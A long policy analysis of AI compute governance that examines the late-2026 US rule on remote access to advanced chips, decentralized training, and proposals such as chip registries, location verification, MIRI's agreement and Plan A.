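For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly mention data centers that rent computing time to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips collapsed in China and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese clients. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

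The US government acted against this practice on November 16, 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit corresponds to

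12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

This limit is low for frontier training. Running at 40 percent of capacity, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. A data center that later begins to provide this much computing power to a Chinese company needs a license, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase. A data center that was already doing so has 90 days to get a license. Suppliers must ask what the data center knows about its customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule extends to a customer in another country who trains models for a Chinese company.

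ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth of China's AI compute is for November 2026. In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly put the share at about 24 percent by the end of the year and forecast 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

Chinese companies that rent computing power overseas have depended very little on scattered machines. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor have about 94 percent of the computing power at the overseas sites that Epoch AI tracks and links to Chinese tenants. The most important gap in the export controls has therefore largely involved a few enormous data centers in known places, which Chinese companies could use because the law seemed to permit it.

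### Dividing a rental among many sites

Now that rentals at large sites require a license, a Chinese developer would have more reason to use several smaller ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology had considered this problem before the rule appeared. The experts reasoned that if a developer could split a run among about ten clusters, a threshold might have to be a tenth the size of the run officials wanted to catch. The November limit is even lower, since a run of 10^26 operations on 48,000 H100s would need at least 64 data centers to keep each one below it.

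BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites whose connections let them pool computing power, divide up work and keep common copies of data, so that they function as one system. A purely digital connection is enough. The firm advises operators to assess whether BIS might treat their sites as one. The new rule depends on whether sites operate together rather than on fast connections, which the bureau's 2024 proposal on reporting clusters used as its test. This makes the new rule a much better fit for low-communication training.

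The rule depends on what the supplier or operator knows, so its effect is less clear when the sites belong to different owners. A company that links its own ten data centers knows it has done so, but if a customer rents from 64 unrelated providers and connects the machines with its own software, each provider may know only about its own small share. Structuring could still work in that case unless the providers compare their records.

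No authority has yet said how the rule applies to decentralized networks. An authority would have to decide whether a contributor's few servers are a data center, whether many contributors who have never dealt with one another are linked, and for whom the network trains its model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS interprets compute "for" a Chinese company to include compute for a customer elsewhere who provides AI models to such a company. That could cover a network that sells access to its model in China. It is much less clear whether it covers a network that publishes its model for anyone to download.

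For now the question has little practical importance. Training Covenant-72B used an average of about 135 B200s at a time, equivalent to about 300 H100s, since a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100. Even if a Chinese company had received the whole network's output, it would have used less than half the limit. A network would have to be thousands of times bigger to make up for the loss of the Johor data centers.

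### How much the rule will stop

ChinaTalk modeled the rule's effect as a delay in China's access to frontier compute. With a three-month delay, China reaches in June the level it would otherwise have reached in March. Each 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, since Chinese companies can learn from American models or steal them.

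The share that the rule stops depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many licenses BIS grants and how much leaks through anyway. Suppose, for example, that the rule covers 95 percent, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 57 percent and causes a delay of about six months. If BIS instead licensed half, and half of the remainder leaked, the rule would stop only 24 percent and the delay would be less than three months.

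There are good reasons to doubt that enforcement will be strict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it, and critics accuse Commerce's leadership of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. BIS will decide applications case by case, without published criteria. Fedasiuk considers the rule a major step but told the Hindustan Times that everything will "come down to enforcement."

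A data center needs no license for computing power that Chinese companies use exclusively for "commercial recommender systems," programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. This exception could be important because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad interpretation would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." Officials would also have to verify what the customer does with the chips, because the same kinds can rank videos or train a language model.

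Some computing power will reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. Officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent a large amount of data center capacity in Malaysia. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.

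The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise cloud companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export control law to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already applied whenever a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data center. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have reason to challenge that interpretation.

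All these weaknesses would exist even if developers could train models only in single data centers. Another weakness, Tang and Tran warn, is that stricter controls on renting could push companies to buy or smuggle chips. Officials would then need better ways to trace hardware, such as location checks.

### Chips that the United States agreed to sell

The US government has itself allowed more advanced chips into China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption of denial for certain export licenses and introduced case-by-case review. The change made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is from the generation before Blackwell. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

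Under the licenses, total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on the way, and buyers must document who will use them. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were likely to make in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.12 million H200s would provide roughly as much computing power as China rents abroad. Just under a million licensed H200s could therefore replace most of the computing power that the November rule might take away.

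China may not buy that many. Its government has reportedly approved imports selectively and sometimes required companies to also buy Chinese chips, because it wants to reduce the country's dependence on American hardware. Tang and Tran think the H200s may serve mainly to fill a gap while Chinese factories expand. Chinese companies can install the chips in one large data center, which would avoid the losses caused by slow connections between sites.

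## Whether a rule that can be evaded is pointless

Export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Malaysia, and a developer that split its training among four cloud providers could stay below a customer threshold. The futility argument's third premise is that gaps like these make the rules pointless. Whether they do depends on what lawmakers want a rule to achieve and on what would happen without it.

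### Futility and perversity

In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) sorted the usual objections to social reform into three types. Perversity is the claim that a measure will have the opposite of its intended effect. Futility is the claim that it will make only superficial changes. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something people already have, as when critics of chip tracking worry about privacy. Hirschman expanded the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In a passage quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, he describes futility as the view that attempts at reform "will simply fail to 'make a dent.'"

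A compute threshold is futile if dangerous models appear just as soon, controlled by the same people and with the same precautions, as they would without it. It is perverse if it leads to more dangerous models or leaves officials knowing less about them. One successful evasion doesn't prove that a threshold is futile or perverse. To prove it futile, a critic would have to show that evaders account for nearly all the danger, or that evasion is so cheap that almost everyone the rule covers will choose it.

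Hirschman remarks that a critic can hardly claim that the same measure will both backfire badly and have no effect, so the two objections usually come from different people. Dean Ball makes both in one essay, arguing that thresholds are probably ineffective and that attempts to control AI will leave governments with less control. The claims are compatible if they concern different aims, since a rule might leave the amount of dangerous development unchanged while making it harder to see. But they are still in some tension, because a rule can drive developers into hiding only if it changes their behavior, which means it has had some effect.

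An argument can fit one of Hirschman's labels and still be right. He noted himself that progressives use the same arguments against the policies of governments they oppose, and The New York Review of Books summarizes his verdict on such objections as only "often wrong." Such an objection was probably right about the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

### What an imperfect rule can still do

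The most obvious use of an imperfect rule is to cover the companies at the frontier. Ball himself writes in Hyperdimensional that thresholds are fine for making sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the federal government about their plans. Officials can still learn what the largest developers are building even if strangers train a much smaller model over the internet.

A rule can also make evasion expensive. A developer that spreads out its training loses some of its chips' output and has to deal with more suppliers. Robi Rahman roughly estimates that reaching 10^26 FLOP on dispersed hardware would cost $3.8 billion, while the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Hardly anyone would spend billions to avoid that law's reporting duties. But a developer could gain a great deal by evading a law that banned large training runs altogether.

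In his Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) accepts much of the futility argument's account of evasion. He describes how small models, decentralized computing and models that anyone can download weaken compute thresholds. He also considers "hidden" models, which might fall below a threshold, exceed it without anyone reporting them, or come from a country where the rule does not apply. He still thinks compute will probably remain an important way to manage the risks of the largest models, and that regulating it may become more important as small models become more capable, because more people will have enough compute to do something dangerous.

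Kembery also describes a case in which the third premise would be true. If dangerous capabilities came to require only a smartphone's computing power, a government would have to regulate almost every device in the world, which he calls an impossible task. As the computing power required fell toward that level, a rule would gradually become less effective, and its main remaining benefit would be delay.

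### How much time a rule might buy

Suppose that a dangerous capability exists in the frontier models of late 2025, and that a rule prevents anyone from developing it except on a decentralized network. With Epoch AI's estimates of a 1,000-fold gap and twentyfold yearly growth, the time t that the largest decentralized runs would need to reach the frontier compute of late 2025 follows from

20^t = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log 20 ≈ 2.3 years.

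A network does not need quite that much compute, because training methods improve. If they become 3 times more efficient each year, a given number of operations produces what three times as many would have produced a year earlier. The network's effective compute then grows 20 × 3 = 60 times a year, and it matches the capability of those models after

log 1,000 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.7 years.

The network would match the capability in about September 2027 and the raw compute in about April 2028, counting from Epoch AI's article at the end of December 2025.

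Both growth rates may be wrong. The largest decentralized runs have recently grown only about fivefold a year. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The uncertainty range is 5.3 to 13 months, or yearly gains of 4.8-fold to 1.9-fold. The table keeps the efficiency gain at threefold a year and varies the growth of the networks.

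| Growth of the largest decentralized runs | Time to reach late 2025's frontier compute | Time to match late 2025's frontier capability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times a year | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 times a year | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 times a year | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

Matching the capability would take 3.1 years with fivefold growth and the slowest of Ho and colleagues' rates. It would take 3.9 years if a large network also wasted five-sixths of its compute, as Epoch AI's naive extrapolation implies. Growth could also stop if contributors lost interest, and then only better methods would bring the networks closer.

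The one large example so far fits the slower estimates. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that is a bit old-fashioned in 2026. That suggests a lag of roughly two to three years, though this is only an informal judgment of one model.

Catching the frontier itself would take much longer, about five years on Epoch AI's original growth rates, and would never happen if the networks grew no faster than the frontier. Better methods do not help the networks catch up, because the leading companies use them too. If both grew fivefold a year, the networks would stay 1,000 times behind, but each new capability would still reach them about 2.6 years after it appeared at the frontier. If the networks kept growing 20-fold a year, this delay would shorten. The gap would shrink to 250-fold by the end of 2026, and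 a capability that first appeared then would reach them about 1.3 years later.

Epoch AI concedes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect, at least where enforcement depends on training in large data centers. Officials cannot count on controlling a model small enough for a decentralized network to train, whatever the law requires. At present, that limit is roughly the size of Covenant-72B's training run, far below the European and Californian thresholds. Decentralized training therefore barely weakens those rules for now, but if lawmakers lowered the thresholds far enough to cover such models, officials could not reliably enforce the rules on them.

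### Wider access and the lead at the top

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown developed a simple model of how a capability can spread while the companies that created it stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations and depends on the price of hardware, and f_a converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A developer that keeps its spending constant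 also gets a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

In their illustration, a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual each keep their spending constant, and none can yet train a model with "Capability X." Successive improvements allow the large company to do so first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company's models are far ahead of Capability X. In reality, leading companies have also increased their spending much faster than others and stopped publishing many of their methods, which widens the gap. This secrecy may also mean that decentralized networks get less than the threefold yearly improvement used in the delay calculation.

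Decentralized training lets many small developers act as a single mid-sized one, so they reach Capability X sooner, but the large company stays ahead. Capabilities also spread for other reasons. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. On that estimate, someone with a thousandth of a frontier company's budget could match its present models in five years in an ordinary data center. Ball's complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date is about this kind of spread.

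How much a compute rule achieves therefore depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the rule stops protecting people once cheaper compute, better methods or a decentralized network puts that level within reach. The rule can remain useful much longer if the danger comes from having the most capable models. In a direct contest, for example, even a small advantage over an opponent may decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues also expect new dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, since those are usually the most capable. They conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time."

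This has exceptions. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvement has no practical use, and smaller developers then catch up with the leaders. Some specialized models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only 10^20 FLOP according to Pilz and colleagues, a thousandth of the executive order's special threshold for biological models. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

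The delay is valuable only if governments and companies use it. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people. A company that finds its model can break into computer systems might use it to find and fix their weaknesses before anyone else has an equally capable model. Governments might require companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. But some attacks are inherently easier than defending against them. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. A rule that delays the spread of such a capability by two years postpones the harm, but preventing it would require something else to change in that time.

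### When companies publish the models anyway

Anyone who wants a capable model outside its developer's control can already download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that other people can run and modify it on their own machines. In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. A decentralized network would take 1.7 years to match a frontier model even on the fastest assumptions in the table, so it would make little difference to what people could get. It would make even less difference if open-weight models were only four months behind.

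A rule can delay access to a capability only until it becomes available by the fastest route. If a company will publish a comparable model within a year, preventing a network from training one in two years doesn't keep the capability from anyone. Theft of a company's parameters could shorten the delay further. Published models are therefore better evidence than decentralized training that compute rules cause little delay. But training thresholds apply to many of the companies that publish models, so the rules can at least require tests before publication.

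Decentralized training would matter more if companies stopped publishing open-weight models. Most of these models come from China, and Alexander thinks the Chinese government could effectively stop its companies from producing them, while a US ban on offering them to American customers would achieve little. AI Futures Project's Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. People would then have more reason to contribute to a decentralized training network, since they could not get new models elsewhere. Epoch AI expects that networks that publish their results could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist, though these would still be behind the frontier.

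The networks might also change who decides what becomes public. Clark (2025) suggested that successful runs could create a new kind of developer, a loose federation of organizations around the world that pool their compute. A government that wants to influence these decisions can now talk to a handful of companies, but it would be harder to do the same with a federation of many members. This is a better reason to watch decentralized training than the quality of its models so far, but it concerns a future in which the larger source of open models is gone.

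### The "War on Drugs" and the medicine factory

Ball warns that trying to control AI could do harm. He writes in Hyperdimensional that policymakers who pretend to control AI are likely to create something like the "War on Drugs," in which they "end up driving much of AI development into the dark." Developers who would have worked openly would hide from the authorities, and the government would know less than before.

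The mechanism is plausible. Kembery expects that a decentralized computing marketplace that began checking identities might lose privacy-minded customers to another marketplace, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. US chip controls may also have backfired by giving Chinese companies a reason to make better use of the chips they had. But Ball offers the drug comparison without examining how far it fits, and calls the outcome "a tale as old as public policy." Hirschman criticized a similar habit in people who argue from perverse effects. In an extract from his 1991 book included in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, he complains that they start from unintended consequences, which should make them less certain, and end up treating society as "wholly predictable."

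Alexander also drew a comparison with drug policy, in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He was answering people who said that Plan A would create a surveillance state, but the comparison applies to Ball's argument too. He agrees that banning cocaine led to violent police raids and powerful cartels. The US government regulates addictive medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax, differently. Factories and the pharmacies that buy from them must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander thinks Plan A's rules for chip factories and data centers are much more like these rules than like a ban on cocaine.

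Under the medicine rules, doctors and patients fill out more forms, people sometimes miss their prescriptions, and there are occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people outside the industry hardly notice the inspections. Alexander expects chip factories to be easier to supervise, since there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. He guesses that chips might become a few percent more expensive. He also estimates that the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year, which would offset a 5 percent increase in less than two months. He is less reassuring about paperwork, and estimates that the chip industry would go from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulations are.

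His comparison shows that strict control of a physical product doesn't have to create a large underground industry. It works less well for finished models, because a thief can copy a stolen model as often as he likes, while a stolen box of pills runs out. Ball also objected mainly to laws that regulate models and their developers, and inspecting a chip factory doesn't tell officials what a developer will do with the chips.

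Hiding would also hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a drug producer. Cocaine from a hidden laboratory works as well as any other, but a frontier company that moved its training onto a decentralized network would lose most of its computing power and the lead that makes its models valuable. This makes Ball's prediction unlikely for the largest companies under present thresholds, since these companies can train whatever they like if they report and test it. A small group that wants one dangerous capability would lose less by hiding, because it may not mind getting that capability a few years late.

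The "War on Drugs" comparison fits better where a law forbids something that many people want. Plan A would impose two such prohibitions, a ban on new open-weight models and a ceiling on training. A company that secretly exceeded the ceiling could get ahead of competitors who obeyed it, so it would have much more reason to hide than a company that only has to file reports. Alexander accepts that the open-weight ban would be a real loss of freedom, but he doesn't expect people's computers to be searched for forbidden models. He thinks the ban would work because the companies that now train open-weight models would stop.

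## Controlling chips earlier: supply chains, registries and location checks

Robi Rahman's simulations suggest that scattered hardware could exceed every training threshold now in force. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* he still recommends that governments track the chips themselves, instead of waiting for a large data center or a finished model to attract attention. Other researchers have come to a similar view. They largely accept the futility argument's second premise, at least for a developer determined to stay hidden, but they reject the fourth because they think governments can control chips before anyone trains a model on them.

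### Two meanings of "earlier"

Acting "earlier" can mean starting before large numbers of untracked chips are in circulation, or acting further up the supply chain, at the factory or the first sale. A government can do either without the other. If it waited until 2035 to make every factory report its deliveries, it would be acting early in the supply chain but late in time. Counting the chips in today's data centers would be a prompt start, but at the far end of the chain.

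The date when governments start tracking chips matters because chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI counts AI chips with the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. If governments tracked every new chip but none of these, and the world's total computing power grew tenfold, the untracked chips would make up only a tenth of the total. But until they wore out, they would still have more than 300 times the computing power of the 48,000 H100s that can perform 10^26 operations in 60 days.

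Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI, the institute where Rahman works. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so officials would have to find the old ones too. They expect this to get harder with delay, because hardware will spread and governments may build large secret facilities, which probably don't exist yet.

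The supply chain matters because few companies are involved. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. A factory's delivery records are the same whether the buyer puts the chips in one hall or in a hundred offices, so supply chain controls don't depend on finding a large data center. These controls are much less useful against a network of gaming computers, because the proposals mostly don't cover consumer hardware.

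### What a registry would record

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which advanced AI chips and where. Rahman recommends a version in which owners must report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald to counter chip smuggling. The manufacturer's sales records would supply the first entry for each chip, and officials could compare later entries with what they find on a visit.

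Rahman expects a registry to work especially well against scattered training, because training that way wastes some of the chips' output and so needs more chips for the same model. A developer who spreads out to avoid a cluster threshold therefore has to account for more hardware. But this only helps if the registry covers most existing chips, and officials can't tell from an entry what the owner does with a chip.

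### Checking a chip's location

Registries rely on owners to report truthfully, so several proposals add a technical check. A trusted server, or "landmark," sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

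Suppose a company exports a chip to Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from it within 6 milliseconds of sending a request. The chip is at most 900 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Satellite positioning would be less reliable because GPS signals are too easy to forge and often don't get through a data center's walls, according to *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;*, a 2025 Greek-language article from Liberal.gr.

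The method works as well for 10,000 chips as for one. Rahman thinks that if enough chips had it, authorities could find the sites of a hidden training run, or would notice when many chips stopped responding. The first claim seems a little optimistic, since even a response within one millisecond shows only that a chip is within 150 kilometers of a landmark. Several landmarks could narrow the area, but officials looking for a room with a few servers would still need an address from the registry and someone to go there. Export controls are an easier case because they mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

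Rahman also discusses two mechanisms that would restrict the chips. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly renews a license. A "fixed set" allows high-bandwidth connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman writes that a fixed set would block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on. This is doubtful, because DiLoCo was designed to work without high-bandwidth connections between sites.

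### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI's proposed agreement originally required any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be registered. Its definition covered chips "networked to perform workloads together," however slow the connection, so it included training spread across sites. But each site might be too small to need registration on its own.

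MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced an amendment under which a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Memory matters for decentralized training because a site that can hold a larger model depends less on slow connections to other sites. Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 BIS proposal set their cluster thresholds by speed alone. Counting memory adds little work for inspectors, who can look it up as easily as a chip's speed.

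MIRI wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In a paper the following month, Rahman estimated the increase at about 50 percent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. That would raise his estimate for such a run from $31 million to about $46 million, which a rich organization could still afford. The developer would also need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which may be the larger effect. Each site requires purchases and staff, which gives officials more chances to notice.

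Rahman considers the burden on everyone else low and notes that standard servers with 640 gigabytes of memory stay well below the limit. That is true of servers with eight H100s, but eight B200s, the minimum a participant in Covenant-72B could contribute, are about as fast as 18 H100s, so a single B200 server would already have to be registered. Dean Ball's complaint that fixed thresholds gradually cover smaller users applies to clusters too.

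### Whistleblowers and inspections

Scattered training also takes more people, because someone has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. Any of these people might report the operation. Rewards for reporting need no new hardware and would work immediately, even for chips sold years ago.

The US Senate has passed a bill along these lines for export control violations, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure way to submit reports and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible one. Employers could not dismiss or harass anyone who reported them. The House still had to vote on the bill. The bill does not cover unauthorized training, and Rahman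 suggests a parallel program that would.

Inspectors could follow up such reports with "challenge inspections," which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. Rahman cites a precedent in the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 inspections a year. Finding one site might produce evidence of others. He also expects ordinary financial investigation to help, because a private company would find it hard to spend millions or billions of dollars on chips without leaving records.

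Rahman rates six measures on how well they would work against private groups and against states, and on how much they would burden people not involved in decentralized training.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
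| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman gives limits on internet speed a high rating against private groups, but he rejects them because they would have to slow ordinary households' connections too, and he doubts a government could impose them. These ratings are his judgments, since nobody has tried the measures against a real network.

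No measure rates above medium against a state. This is a serious weakness for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would mainly worry about the other. MIRI's April post calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. The paper is more cautious and relies on combining all the recommended measures with conventional intelligence work.

### MIRI's agreement and Plan A

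Two groups have built such measures into detailed plans for an agreement. MIRI wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their plan would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been over the limit. Covenant-72B, at about half the limit, would have needed approval.

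Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in monitored facilities. *Article VII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, which covers checking how people use chips, provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to check whether the owner described it correctly. If they could not adequately check some chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

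The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, would let AI development continue under supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, called "whitesites," that each country's auditors could visit. Factories, buyers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. The two countries would set a common limit on how capable models may be and raise it together.

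The plans take nearly opposite views of research. Plan A would require companies to publish the methods behind their models, while MIRI would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues' reason bears directly on the 16-chip limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, officials have to watch clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over what people can train. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to a single one after

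log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

A few years later, consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

The plans also differ in how many missing chips they can tolerate. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because manufacturers have customer records and most chips are in enormous data centers. The missing 1.5 percent of today's total would equal about 235,000 H100s. Running in one place at 40 percent of capacity, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and 10^26 in 12 days. One group is unlikely to hold them all, but even a small part would be enough to break MIRI's limit.

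Plan A can tolerate losing more chips because the supervised data centers would keep growing, so a secret project would fall further behind in computing power. The plan calculates that a country training a dangerous military AI on the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the project, says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have substantial uncertainty. A reader's comment on the post quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal.

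### What needs an agreement with China

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways one country can check on another into those it can use alone, those that require access for inspectors and those that require agreements about hardware. MIRI's plan and Plan A depend on all three. Neither would work as designed without China, because American officials cannot enter Chinese data centers or supervise Chinese chip factories without its consent. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal.

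The individual measures require much less. The United States could, on its own, set up a registry of chips on its territory, count memory in its reporting rules and reward whistleblowers. It can also require location checks on chips that American companies export. Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, where important suppliers are based, but not of China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that BIS keep track of sales of American chips. It also suggests that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures that both countries could use if they later want an agreement.

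### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the bill as introduced would require companies to add a "location verification mechanism" to advanced chips under export controls within six months, and to tell BIS if anyone diverted or tampered with their products. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate later put a version in its annual defense bill. In November 2026, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* that the Trump administration had discussed the proposal with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

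On December 3, 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defense package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism," wording that may let companies comply without measuring signal delays. The act covers only exported chips, so it would not help officials find a training network inside the United States.

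An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the agreement in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are for US government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. Tracking customers who don't cooperate is harder, and the announcement provides no evidence on whether it would work.

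Lawmakers included two related bills in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would intervene further up the supply chain by pressing allies to restrict chipmaking machines.

### Old, smuggled and foreign chips

Chips already sold are the largest gap in any plan based on new hardware. Rahman notes that most of the proposed mechanisms don't exist on current chips, and that manufacturers can add them later only if the chips already have suitable firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The gap would last as long as the old chips remain useful, and finding them would depend on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

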